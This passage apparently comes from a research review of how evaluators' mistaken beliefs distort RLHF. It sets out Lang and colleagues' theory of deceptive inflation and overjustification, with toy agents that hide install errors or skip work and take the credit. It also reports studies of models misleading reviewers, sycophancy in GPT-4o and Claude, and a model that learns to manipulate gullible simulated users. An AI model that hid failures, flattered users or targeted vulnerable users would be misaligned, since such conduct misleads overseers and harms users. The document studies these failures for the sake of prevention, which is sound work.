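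More observations resolve the ambiguity only if we make assumptions about how a person reasons. If Alice could see that Bob's hand was worse than hers, she would call if she wanted money and fold if she wanted Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people would work it out this way in practice, but this assumes that Alice believes what she sees and reasons sensibly about it. Without that assumption, we could always explain the new behaviour by adding another error. They prove that the ambiguity remains even if the learner knows what a person would do in every situation.

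Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and planner together, and find that this preference doesn't help. Reversing both the goal and the planner barely lengthens the program, so the opposite pair is about as simple as the original. Some useless pairs are among the simplest. In one, a person has no goals and just does what she does. In another, her only goal is to do exactly what she does at each moment, so she can never make a mistake.

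A realistic account would have to be longer, because human errors are so specific. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer, but they do not prove it. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that describes the right answer in one character.

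They don't conclude that learning goals is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Software needs such assumptions too, and can't get them from behaviour alone.

Gong and Zhang reply that the proof allows any planner. GeReL specifies how a person turns goals and beliefs into ratings, which rules out most of the strange pairs. This is only a partial answer, because Alice reasons perfectly in both rows of the poker example and only her goals and beliefs differ. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that more than one solution can fit the ratings.

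### Asking people what they believe

The simplest way to tell the two Alices apart is to ask Alice how likely she is to win. If she says 90%, she wants the money. Developers could likewise ask evaluators what they expect each action to lead to, as well as which action they prefer.

Asking raters about their beliefs makes each rating more expensive, and the developers have to know which beliefs to ask about. Elfie's routes depended mainly on whether the ground was slippery, but a rating of a chatbot's advice may depend on dozens of beliefs. The answers can also be incomplete. In Elfie's trial, answers to the question about slipping accounted for just over half of the message's effect on grass and a third of its effect on ice.

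Developers could also collect beliefs through comparisons. *RENEW* (2026) proposes asking people which of two imagined sequences is more realistic instead of which they want. Suppose an AI system's model of a maze wrongly lets the agent pass through walls. Someone who wants the agent to reach the exit may prefer the impossible route because it is faster, but she would reject it as unrealistic. *RENEW* uses such answers to correct the model, which makes sense for walls because people know walls are solid. It would make less sense for judging how a chatbot's reply affects an exam five months later, because people's expectations may be wrong. Developers could still use the answers to learn what the evaluators expect.

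Asking evaluators to explain their choices might also help. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used such explanations to stop reward models from relying on irrelevant features, and improved reward accuracy by up to 1.5 times when conditions changed. An explanation can reveal a false belief, such as "the canal path is dangerous" when the path is safe, though the study did not look for these.

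### Assuming more about people

Developers can infer people's beliefs from tasks whose goal the developers already know, instead of asking about them. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) did this with people playing a computer game. The players' actions made more sense under the rules they seemed to believe in than under the real rules. The software could then infer what a player was trying to do and adjust the controls to match, which improved their play. This method can help in learning new goals only if people hold the same beliefs in the new task.

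Other methods make assumptions about how people reason. The AI researcher Rohin Shah told the podcast AXRP (2020) that he had tried to have software learn human biases because existing methods assumed that people act optimally, which is clearly false, and listing every bias by hand seemed hard. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people whose behaviour changes as they learn a task. Marklund and Van Roy's method, which uses the bootstrapped return, assumes that an evaluator imagines every future by the same rules.

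These methods can reinterpret ratings that developers already have, which is cheaper than collecting new ones. But a slightly wrong assumption about what a person believes can lead to a badly wrong goal. Suppose a woman accepts a bet in which she wins 1,000 points if a coin lands heads and loses 1,000 if it lands tails. She believes that heads has a 51% chance, so she expects to gain 20 points. If the software assumes that she believes the chance is 50%, it calculates an expected gain of zero and has to explain her choice in some other way. Because its assumption is off by one percentage point, it might wrongly infer that she enjoys betting for its own sake and values it at 20 points.

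Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove a general result of this kind. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the software is wrong about how a person thinks the world works, however slightly, the distance between the true and the learned reward can be about 0.5, which means the two are nearly unrelated. An error in the assumed discount factor can have the same effect.

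This is a worst case, and most real mistakes will probably do less harm. Skalse and Abate suggest that developers may be able to avoid it by limiting which reward functions the software considers. In the betting example, developers could rule out a love of betting, but then the software could never learn that the woman loves betting if she does.

### Teaching evaluators first

Developers can also tell evaluators the facts before they give ratings. Elfie's trial suggests that this can work, since a short message changed people's feedback. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) mentions an earlier study by the same researchers in which students' preferences about education changed once they learned that some of their beliefs were wrong. If evaluators are rating a robot, developers could add an honest description of what it can and can't do. The results of Dandekar and colleagues support this approach.

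Teaching takes time, and evaluators may need new lessons for each kind of task. Developers also have to replace earlier ratings, which still contain the old mistakes. And an explanation doesn't always change how people judge, as with the people who kept underestimating exponential growth after the researchers explained it.

A larger risk is that the developers are wrong. Elfie's participants could not check what they read, and both messages changed their feedback. If developers give every evaluator the same false information, it can bias all the ratings in the same way.

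Developers also can't teach evaluators about consequences that nobody knows. Before they can tell evaluators how a finished essay in January affects a student's exam in June, someone has to follow some students until the exam.

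## When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Evaluators can misjudge the past as well as the future. A chatbot may read twenty web pages before it answers, and a coding agent may run hundreds of commands, but the person who rates the result often sees only a short answer or a log and has to guess the rest. *RLHS* treats this as a different problem from mispredicting what happens after a conversation ends. Here the facts already exist, but the evaluator doesn't have them.

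The mathematics of the two problems is much the same, though, and researchers have worked it out in most detail for hidden facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines overestimation and underestimation for RLHF and proves how training affects them.

### Apparent and true return

In their model, the agent sees everything that happens and the evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log. Call the full course of events s and the observation o. The evaluator's belief B(s | o) is the probability she gives to each possible course of events after seeing o. She values what she saw at the average return she expects under that belief:

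apparent return = sum over every possible s of B(s | o) × G(s),

where G(s) is the true return of s. If a log leaves her equally unsure between something worth 0 and something worth −6, its apparent return is −3. When she compares two logs, she chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, but with apparent returns in place of true ones. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. Given enough comparisons, it therefore learns the apparent return, up to a constant, and trains the agent to maximise that.

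Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's error into two parts:

overestimation error = max(0, apparent return − true return)

underestimation error = max(0, true return − apparent return)

This is the forecast error from earlier sections, applied to a whole course of events instead of a single action. At least one of the two errors is zero for any one course of events, but both can be nonzero on average for a policy, because it leads to different events on different occasions.

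They then compare the policy that RLHF learns with the policy that is truly best:

- The learned policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent return.
- It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower average true return.

Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated both behaviors on the podcast AXRP with memories of being told to clean the house as a child. Deceptive inflation is sweeping the dirt under the couch. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents, who were trying to watch television, could see him working. They could see that he really was cleaning, but walking through the room slowed the work and blocked the screen.

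Emmons said that the definition of "deceptive" covers behaviour learned by trial and error, as long as it leaves people with worse beliefs and wins approval by doing so. The definition does not depend on what the agent intends or understands.

### Why one of the two must appear

The central theorem says that if RLHF learns a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It assumes that:

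1. The same events always produce the same observation.
2. The evaluator chooses by apparent return, as described above. Her beliefs can otherwise be as wrong as you like.
3. Training has unlimited comparisons and finds a policy with the highest possible apparent return.
4. The truly best policy doesn't also have the highest apparent return.

The proof is short. For every course of events,

overestimation error − underestimation error = apparent return − true return,

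and so the same holds for a policy's averages. The learned policy looks better than the best policy but is really worse, so the right-hand side is larger for the learned policy. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which can happen only if overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down. If overestimation has gone up, the learned policy also looks better, and that is deceptive inflation. If underestimation has gone down, the learned policy is also truly worse, and that is overjustification.

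The result follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is hard to dispute, but we can't use it to predict how often RLHF will go wrong or how serious the mistake will be. It also covers methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, since those methods optimize the same apparent return.

The argument doesn't depend on why the evaluator is wrong, so it should also apply to forecasts. For example, an evaluator might see a chatbot's reply to a student in January but not her exam in June. Training could then favour finished essays that look more useful than they turn out to be. It could also favour a tutor that keeps quizzing the student to show how much she has learned, using up time she needed for writing.

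### Hiding the errors

Two small examples show how these failures arise. In one, an agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can now try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the card for calculations. A successful installation is worth 10 points, a failed one −5, and stopping without trying 0. The agent can also add an option that suppresses error messages. A hidden failure is worth −6, because people dislike having errors hidden from them.

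The evaluator sees only the log. If it mentions CUDA, she knows whether the installation worked. If it doesn't, the agent either stopped or hid a failure. Call the probability she gives to a hidden failure her suspicion, h. A silent log then has an apparent return of −6h. If the installation works half the time, the returns are:

| The agent's choice | True return | Apparent return, h = 0.5 | Apparent return, h = 0.9 |
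|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

At h = 0.5, the agent learns to hide errors. When the installation fails, the evaluator values the silent log at −3 although the true value is −6, so she overestimates by 3. This happens half the time, so her average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero under the best policy, which is to install with errors shown. Hiding errors in this way is called deceptive inflation. A more suspicious evaluator can prevent it, because the agent benefits from hiding a failure only if she values a silent log above a visible error. That requires −6h > −5, so the benefit disappears once h exceeds 5/6.

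Suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so that the agent should stop:

| The agent's choice | True return | Apparent return, h = 0.5 | Apparent return, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |
| Install and show errors | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −4.4 | −1.7 | −3.9 |

The trusting evaluator again teaches the agent to hide errors. The suspicious evaluator teaches it to attempt a hopeless installation in full view, because if it stopped, she would probably assume that it had tried, failed and covered up. She underestimates the return from stopping by 5.4 points, and the agent gives up 3.5 points of true return to avoid that underestimate, which is an example of overjustification.

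The evaluator would reach the wrong result at any level of suspicion, because installing with errors hidden always looks better than stopping. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while installing with errors hidden leaves the same silent log nine times in ten and a visible success the tenth time.

### Writing too much in the log

In the other example, the agent has installed Python and can also install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. This time the ordinary command reports only errors, so a successful installation produces no output. With a different option, the agent can produce a long log showing that the installation worked. Success is worth 5 points, or 4 with the long log, because the evaluator would rather not read it. Failure is worth −1, and the evaluator always sees it. The chance of success is again one half, so the ordinary command is actually the best choice, with an expected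 return of 2, compared with 1.5 for the long log and 0 for stopping.

When the log is silent, the evaluator has to decide whether the agent installed NumPy quietly or did nothing. Let t be her trust, the probability she gives to a quiet success. A silent log then has an apparent return of 5t. At t = 0.9 that is 4.5, which the agent can get for certain by doing nothing, whereas any attempt to install NumPy might fail visibly. The agent learns to stop after installing Python and gets credit for work it didn't do. At t = 0.1, doing nothing appears to be worth 0.5, the ordinary command −0.25, and the long log 1.5, which is its true return. The agent then learns to produce long logs, even though nobody wants them.

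The switch comes at t = 0.3, and the ordinary command never scores highest on either side of it. Lang and colleagues trained agents across a range of beliefs and penalties to check the predicted switching points. The results matched the predictions in every CUDA case and all but four NumPy cases.

Overjustification may not always be bad. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, suggested that someone worried about what an AI system is doing wrong might gladly accept a slightly lower return from an agent that keeps people well informed. The long log lowers the true return by only half a point, while an agent that does nothing and gets the credit lowers it by two.

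### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If developers knew what the evaluator believed after each log, they could stop treating her choices as judgments of what really happened. The software would look for rewards whose average under her beliefs explains her choices. Lang and colleagues compared this with standard training in four cases, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly:

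| Task | Chance of success | Belief after a silent log | Best choice | Standard training learns to | With beliefs modelled, the agent learns to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install, show errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Install, show errors | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Install quietly | Stop | Install quietly |
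| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Install quietly | Install with long log | Install quietly |

Standard training failed in all four cases, and modelling the evaluator's beliefs fixed three. Each result was the same in ten training runs.

In the third case, the agent that stops after Python counts as overjustifying as well as deceptively inflating, even though it explains nothing. Because it never installs NumPy, it never has a quiet success for the evaluator to underestimate, so its average underestimation error falls from 0.25 to zero. The definitions depend on changes in the evaluator's errors, so the labels don't always match what we would call covering up or showing off.

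### What the ratings can't reveal

In the first case, even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs wasn't enough to determine how much she values each outcome. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose that after seeing a success, the evaluator thinks the agent was equally likely to have used either command. The software can then learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from her choices, which is 10. It could correctly conclude that both are worth 10, but it could also conclude that success is worth 0 with errors shown and 20 with errors hidden. An agent trained on the second conclusion would hide its errors.

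In general, the returns that fit all the evaluator's choices are exactly those of the form

learned return = true return + G′ + a constant,

where G′ is any return that averages to zero under her beliefs after every possible observation. (G′ must also be a sum of rewards for individual situations, as returns normally are.) Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the true return up to a constant, which makes no difference to the best policy. If it contains anything else, more comparisons won't help.

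The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the evaluator can't tell a quiet success from stopping after Python. Doing nothing at all, failing to install NumPy at the very start, and installing Python but then failing to install NumPy each leave an unmistakable log. The software can use her ratings of those three outcomes to work out the value of stopping after Python. It can then combine that value with her ratings of silent logs to work out the value of a quiet success.

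The second CUDA case does have ambiguity, so modelling beliefs was not guaranteed to work there in theory. Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. They also give an example in which a developer who models beliefs correctly can still pick a return that fits the choices perfectly but leads to worse behaviour than standard training does.

### How far the model reaches

The software needs the evaluator's beliefs as input, but in practice nobody has a list of the probabilities she gives to every possible course of events, and those probabilities differ between people. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned return. This is more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's worst case in the previous section, but the error can grow larger as the beliefs come closer to leaving an ambiguity.

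The evaluator in the model also calculates expected returns correctly from her beliefs, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues regard this as an optimistic assumption and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. One of their examples supports this. An agent can do a job carefully, do it sloppily or leave it undone. Careful and sloppy work look the same, except that careful work occasionally fails and visibly leaves the job undone. If the ratings favour jobs that look finished, the agent will work sloppily, because sloppy work always looks finished. If they favour jobs left undone, it will do nothing. Because the evaluator can't tell careful work from sloppy work, she can't get the careful work she wants, however she makes her choices.

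A more questionable assumption is that the evaluator's beliefs stay the same while the agent changes. If she knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, the average apparent return would equal the true one, and the problem would disappear. In the first CUDA example, an evaluator who learned that the agent always hides its errors would treat every silent log as a failure. She would then value hiding errors at 2 points and showing them at 2.5, so new ratings would push the agent back towards showing them. Developers who collect ratings throughout training give evaluators a chance to correct their beliefs in this way, but only if somebody tells the evaluators what actually happened in the runs with silent logs.

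The examples have about seven situations and a few possible actions. They prove that these failures can happen and show what the failures depend on, but not how common they are in a chatbot or coding agent.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, tried to make the approach more realistic. People don't hold probabilities over entire courses of events. They are more likely to think in terms of *features*, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball or whether a program is correct. In the new model, the evaluator adds up the features she believes are present, each multiplied by how much she values it:

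apparent return = sum over features of (believed strength × value).

The true return has the same form, with each feature's real strength in place of the believed one.

In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the software has information that these evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can attribute their approval to grasping and then reward real grasps.

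The model also covers evaluators who see everything but can't understand it. Someone may read every line of a mathematical proof and still misjudge whether it is correct.

The software can recover the true return if the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough. Suppose every video that convinces her the robot grasped the ball also convinces her, to the same degree, that the robot was gentle. Then the software can learn only the combined value of grasping and gentleness from her ratings. If some videos look to her like rough grasps, the software can separate the two values. Lang and Forré call a model *complete* if no such ambiguity remains, and prove that a model is complete whenever weighted combinations of her beliefs can reproduce every combination of features that really occurs.

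Developers don't have a list of an evaluator's features either. Lang and Forré prove that they can do without one if their model is general enough to represent everything the true model could, and is itself complete. Completeness is harder to achieve in a more general model, because the ratings have to distinguish more features. Lang and Forré suggest building the model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain most of the concepts people use. The paper is purely theoretical, so we don't yet know whether this works.

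A developer could also let evaluators see more. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive ratings based on everything that happened with many cheap ones based on logs. This works for facts that were hidden from evaluators, but not for effects that haven't happened yet.

### Evidence from language models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models further with RLHF and asked people to judge outputs from before and after this training without knowing which was which.

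In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. The researchers ran this task separately with two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could write tests and run it. In both tasks, the evaluators had all the information they needed but not enough time to check it all.

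After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators' own accuracy fell:

| Task | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
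| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people did worse than chance, although they put in at least as much effort as before RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests, against 58% for the original model's program, but it was the only one of the two to pass all the evaluator's own tests.

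This closely resembles deceptive inflation, but there is reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF caused it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that their evidence isn't comprehensive because they didn't redo the others.

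The programming task also departed from normal RLHF by design. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They had seen evaluators rely on such tests, and the reward matched people's judgments almost as closely as those judgments matched one another. But a model trained to pass simple tests will naturally fool evaluators who write simple tests. The error rates in the table fairly measure how people judged these outputs, but not how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

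Later studies found similar effects. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and statements that are true but misleading. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that small language-model agents trained only on visible results learned to break rules where the evaluator couldn't see it. The marketplace result is closer to the main concern, misjudged consequences, because a shopper who believes a misleading answer finds out how good the answer was only after buying the product.

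## What users approve now and regret later

Users of an AI assistant are in some ways better placed to judge it than paid evaluators, because they know their own circumstances and live with the results of its advice. But they often rate a reply soon after reading it, so their ratings, too, are partly predictions of how the advice will turn out.

### Rated conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks:

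- *Reality distortion*: Claude confirms a doubtful belief, for example that a user's colleagues are spying on him.
- *Value judgment distortion*: a user leaves a moral verdict to Claude, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: a user hands over a personal decision, or has Claude write a message that ought to express her own feelings.

One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test with so few levels.

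The severe rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column also includes conversations with moderate risk, in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

| | Severe risk | Signs that the distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
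| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The risks varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a second sample of 563,612 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of these ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk, for all three kinds of distortion and in every subject area.

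This evidence is observational and has several weaknesses. Users choose whether to rate, and they may do so mainly when a conversation was especially good or bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user who gave a high rating may have liked something other than the risky part. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. A risky conversation also isn't necessarily harmful, since a message that Claude wrote may say exactly what the user meant.

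Timing could also explain part of the difference. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. A random sample of conversations from June to October 2025 would score about three points above the overall baseline, whatever they were about. The safest conclusion is the one Sharma and colleagues draw, that if users noticed these risks and disliked them, they would probably rate the conversations lower.

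### After users have acted

The ratings looked different when a conversation contained signs that the user had already acted. For action and value judgment distortion, the share of positive ratings was well below the baseline. In a typical case of action distortion, a user sent a message that Claude had drafted to a partner or relative, it went badly, and the user came back to complain. A summary of about 50 such cases includes remarks like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (An AI model wrote the summary and paraphrased the remarks to protect users' privacy.)

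The study didn't follow the same people over time, so it doesn't show that people changed their minds. The classifier also used expressions of regret as one sign that a distortion had happened. A user who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the result would probably not be counted, so the low ratings partly result from the definition. The finding shows that some users regret following advice, but not how many of those who first approved of it later regretted it. The count of regrets is probably too low, because people who regret sending a message may never tell Claude.

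Reality distortion was the exception. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more positive ratings than the baseline, even though some had ended relationships, lost money or confronted supposed conspirators. Most continued to hold those beliefs. Collecting ratings later, a remedy examined in the next section, can't correct a forecast if the user never recognises that it was wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would steer an assistant toward the risky replies that users approve of. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite risky replies, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the ones scored highest by a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Picking from more replies barely changed the share of risky ones. That is better than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but the reward model also did little to discourage risky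 replies. The true effect is uncertain because the conversations were artificial and the AI model that graded the replies was inconsistent.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI trained an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had to withdraw it. The new version was more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

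OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the model's memory of users and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

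An example with invented numbers shows how adding a thumbs signal can put a flattering reply ahead of a frank one. Suppose the main signal scores the frank reply one point above the flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply three points above the frank one. If thumbs get 10% of the weight, the frank reply is ahead by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. If they get 30%, it is behind by 0.2 points. With the same scores from both signals, the flattering reply leads whenever thumbs get more than 25% of the weight.

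OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. So the episode is good evidence that user feedback can contribute to sycophancy, but we can't tell how much it contributed in this case.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the model's sycophancy. None of them checked for it specifically, and the automatic tests looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one, and these users liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users had reacted well.

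The A/B test used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users overrate flattering answers, they do so in both the training data and the test, so the test repeats the mistake rather than revealing it. Choosing updates this way also leads to the optimizer's curse, because the most overrated update is the most likely to win.

In its first account, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That fits a forecast error, since a compliment that pleases someone once may grate by the tenth time, or may encourage a bad decision. Users' ratings may have helped to cause the problem, but user feedback was also among the signals that helped OpenAI recognise it over the weekend.

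Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned trial periods with volunteers before some launches. It didn't say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it described as often useful. These measures give the company more chances to catch a model that has learned from mistaken ratings, but they don't make the ratings more accurate.

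### Training on simulated users

No company would deliberately train an assistant on thumbs alone to see how bad it could get. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did so with simulated users. They took a small language model that already had safety training, had other language models play its users, trained it on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. The simulated users had weaknesses that the researchers chose:

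| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the fault, which users couldn't see | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk users out of the trip |
| Whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
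| Politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In two of the settings, the consequences come later. A traveller with no ticket finds out at the airport, and a new smoker may not see the harm for decades. Williams and colleagues list short-sightedness about such consequences among the reasons real users might give this behaviour good ratings.

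The experiment doesn't show how often real users reward harmful responses. The researchers built the weaknesses in, and they call the smoking setting unrealistic. But they also found that a model can learn harmful behaviour even when very few users have a weakness. In the therapy setting, they described some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and made only those users reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% of users were like this, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

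Even a small minority of users can teach a model to give them encouragement instead of honest advice, if the model can tell them apart. Suppose 98 users in every 100 reward honest advice and two reward encouragement. A model that has to treat everyone alike learns honesty, because honesty earns 98 thumbs up and encouragement earns two. A model that can tell the users apart earns all 100 by giving each user what they reward. A check of its average behaviour would find little wrong, because it is still honest with 98 users in 100.

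Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but in some settings the model learned subtler manipulation that the judge missed.

### Flattery in real quarrels

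Experiments suggest that many people like flattery, not just the gullible. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how readily 11 AI models side with their users. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts about quarrels from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

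Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested what such answers do. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. At random, they got either a version that affirmed what they had done or one that didn't. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. Everyone then answered questions on a seven-point scale:

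| Effect of the affirming reply | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

People who got the affirming chatbot also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, whether the quarrel was imagined or real. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person didn't significantly weaken its influence on their judgment or willingness to make amends, and neither did making the reply's style more machine-like.

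Because Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, this is stronger evidence than the ratings of Claude. But they measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone apologised. The real quarrels were also chosen to be ambiguous, so some people may have been right to think they had done nothing wrong. For them, an apology wouldn't necessarily have been a better outcome.

If the affirming replies did mislead people, the error differs from those in earlier sections. A gardener's mistaken belief about apple trees exists before anyone asks her to rate anything. Here the reply changes what the evaluator believes, and she then rates the reply based on that new belief. If the reply convinces her that she was right all along, she has reason to think the advice was good.

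### What users know that models don't

With so many problems, developers might prefer to drop user feedback and let AI judges rate the answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that this would throw away valuable information. They studied corrections that users write during a conversation, such as pointing out a mistake in the previous answer. Two models revised the answers, once with the user's correction and once without it:

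| | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The results for planted errors are more convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong, and the automatic verdicts agreed closely with human checkers. In the real conversations, a revision counted as "fixed" if it did what the user had asked, which is easier for a model that has read the request, and human checkers often disagreed with the automatic verdicts.

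An AI judge was poor at recognising improvements that came from user feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the fixed one in 34% of cases when the larger model had written the revisions, and in 54% when the smaller one had. The judge tended to reward improvements in style. Models acting as judges also found it harder to notice problems they couldn't fix alone, so AI judges may be least reliable where the user's correction is most needed.

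This evidence concerns written corrections, which contain much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But even a message saying only that the answer was wrong, which is close to a thumbs-down, raised the share of planted errors fixed from 86.3% to 89.7% for the larger model and from 49.2% to 59.5% for the smaller one. The models used the feedback to revise individual answers. The researchers expect it would help as much in training, but they haven't shown this.

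These findings are compatible with the evidence on flattery because the two concern different kinds of judgment. A user who complains that a program crashes has already seen the consequence, but one who approves of a message to her brother has to guess how he will take it. This suggests that complaints may often be more trustworthy than praise, since a complaint usually reports something that has gone wrong, while praise also assumes that nothing will go wrong later.

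### Mistake or preference

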